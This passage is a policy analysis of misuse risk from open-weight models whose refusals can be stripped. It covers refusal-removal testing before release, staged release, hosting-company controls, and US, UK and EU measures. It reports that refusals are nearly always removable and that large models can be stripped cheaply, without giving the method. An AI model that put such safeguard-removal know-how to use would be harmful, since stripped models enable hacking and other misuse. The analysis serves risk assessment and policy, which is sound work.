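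### Testing removal before release

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try to remove their own models' refusals before publishing the weights, and to publish the result. If removal works and the model is highly capable, the organisation thinks a controlled release, or none, may be proportionate. It knew of no developer that had published such a test for a major open-weight release. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss comes close to such a test, because the team trained the model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding to release it. Under OpenAI's framework, tests should also reflect the access attackers will have, including fine-tuning if the company plans to publish the weights.

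A test gives the developer an estimate of O while they can still act on it, though the test itself doesn't change any term in the calculation. If the developer then withholds the weights, or filters dangerous material out of the training data before releasing them, O stays lower than it would have been. Refusals can nearly always be removed, so the useful result is how capable the model is without them. A release rule based only on whether refusals survive would block almost every open model, including weak ones that add nothing to what people can already download.

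Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights. That was long enough for the British and American institutes to test the model and publish a preliminary assessment, but hardly long enough for Moonshot to retrain a model of that size in response. A longer first stage would delay the rise in O by the added time, and also delay defenders who depend on open models.

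Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. If that frontier includes closed models, this aim would still allow an open model as good at hacking as the best closed one. C − O would then be zero, and the closed model's safeguards would add no protection against anyone able to run the open one. A stricter rule would keep each release a fixed distance behind the best closed model, or below a fixed level of ability. Moonshot would find it hard to stay a fixed distance behind, since closed developers don't always disclose what their best models can do.

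### What hosting companies control

Stripped models are easy to find. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, says every open-weight model has such a version. Removing these files from the site would lower O a little for novices, who rely on other people's work. It would hardly affect a mid-tier group, which can strip even a very large model for about $10,000 or less. Copies people have already made would also remain.

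Companies that run models for customers have more influence over novices. Tech Against Terrorism wants them to make proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. In the illustrative case, a novice gets 35 from an easily available hosted model and 15 without one. If identity checks and monitoring kept all such novices out, safeguard value would rise from 5 points back to 25. Improving the closed model's filters could not do this, because S is already below O.

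Some large hosts leave this work to others. Microsoft says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and makes customers responsible for judging their risks, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The developer of an open model can impose conditions through its licence. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that offer models as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million, and Moonshot could use such agreements to require monitoring. But a startup can stay below that threshold, and a criminal host would ignore the licence.

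Cloud companies that rent out bare machines are in a weaker position, because they usually don't inspect what customers run on them. They can still check who is renting eight data-centre cards and respond to reports of abuse. These steps might raise the cost and risk for a mid-tier group and so lower its O slightly, but the group could rent elsewhere.

### Government measures

A Just Security article argues that the United States should test Chinese models, turn the results into standards, and only then restrict models. Its author, who used to work on AI diplomacy at the State Department, wants to weaken China's AI developers as well as reduce misuse, so some of the proposals serve an aim that the calculation doesn't cover. The table gives the proposals' status in August 2026.

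| US measure | Status | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of Chinese open models | CAISI had published five reports since January 2025 | None, but C and O become less uncertain |
| Testing standards from NIST | NIST can issue them but can't make them binding | O, if hosts refuse models that fail |
| Ban on US companies hosting Chinese models | Possible under existing Commerce Department powers | O, for people who need hosted access |
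| Tighter controls on advanced chips | Bills pending, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act | Future values of O |

Testing is cheap compared with the other options. Just Security estimates that a robust programme at CAISI would cost $60 million a year. If better tests halved the standard errors on C and O from 10 points to 5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 14 to 7. A safeguard value of 15 would then be about two standard errors above zero, enough to be fairly confident that the safeguards have some effect. Publishing results quickly also matters. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but according to Just Security the results went unpublished for months.

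A hosting ban could reach the Palo Alto startup that sells access to a stripped GLM-5.3, because it is an American company running a Chinese model. The ban would therefore be one of the few legal measures that affect novices directly. It couldn't recall copies people have already downloaded, as Just Security acknowledges, and it wouldn't cover stripped versions of American models such as Llama or gpt-oss. It might also stop another company in Hugging Face's position from using the best open model to investigate an attack. A rule requiring any host of a stripped model to check its customers, wherever the model was made, would address misuse better.

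Chip controls work more slowly, and new ones wouldn't reduce what GLM-5.3 can already do. Suppose the mid-tier group's result with the best unguarded closed model rises by 3 points a month, so that a five-month lag produces the 15-point gap between C and O. Lengthening the lag to seven months would widen the gap to 21 points. Existing controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from building strong models, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says that Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and through Thailand.

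An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, along with classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer that takes part learns more about its model, but O changes only if the developer withholds the weights. The British government has contributed mainly through UK AISI's testing, which also informs the estimate without changing any of its terms.

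The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules. It exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose this risk must assess and reduce it whether or not they publish the weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single process for meeting these duties and those of California's frontier AI law. Such laws could lower future values of O by making a developer filter, delay or withhold a model, but they don't affect copies that attackers have already downloaded.
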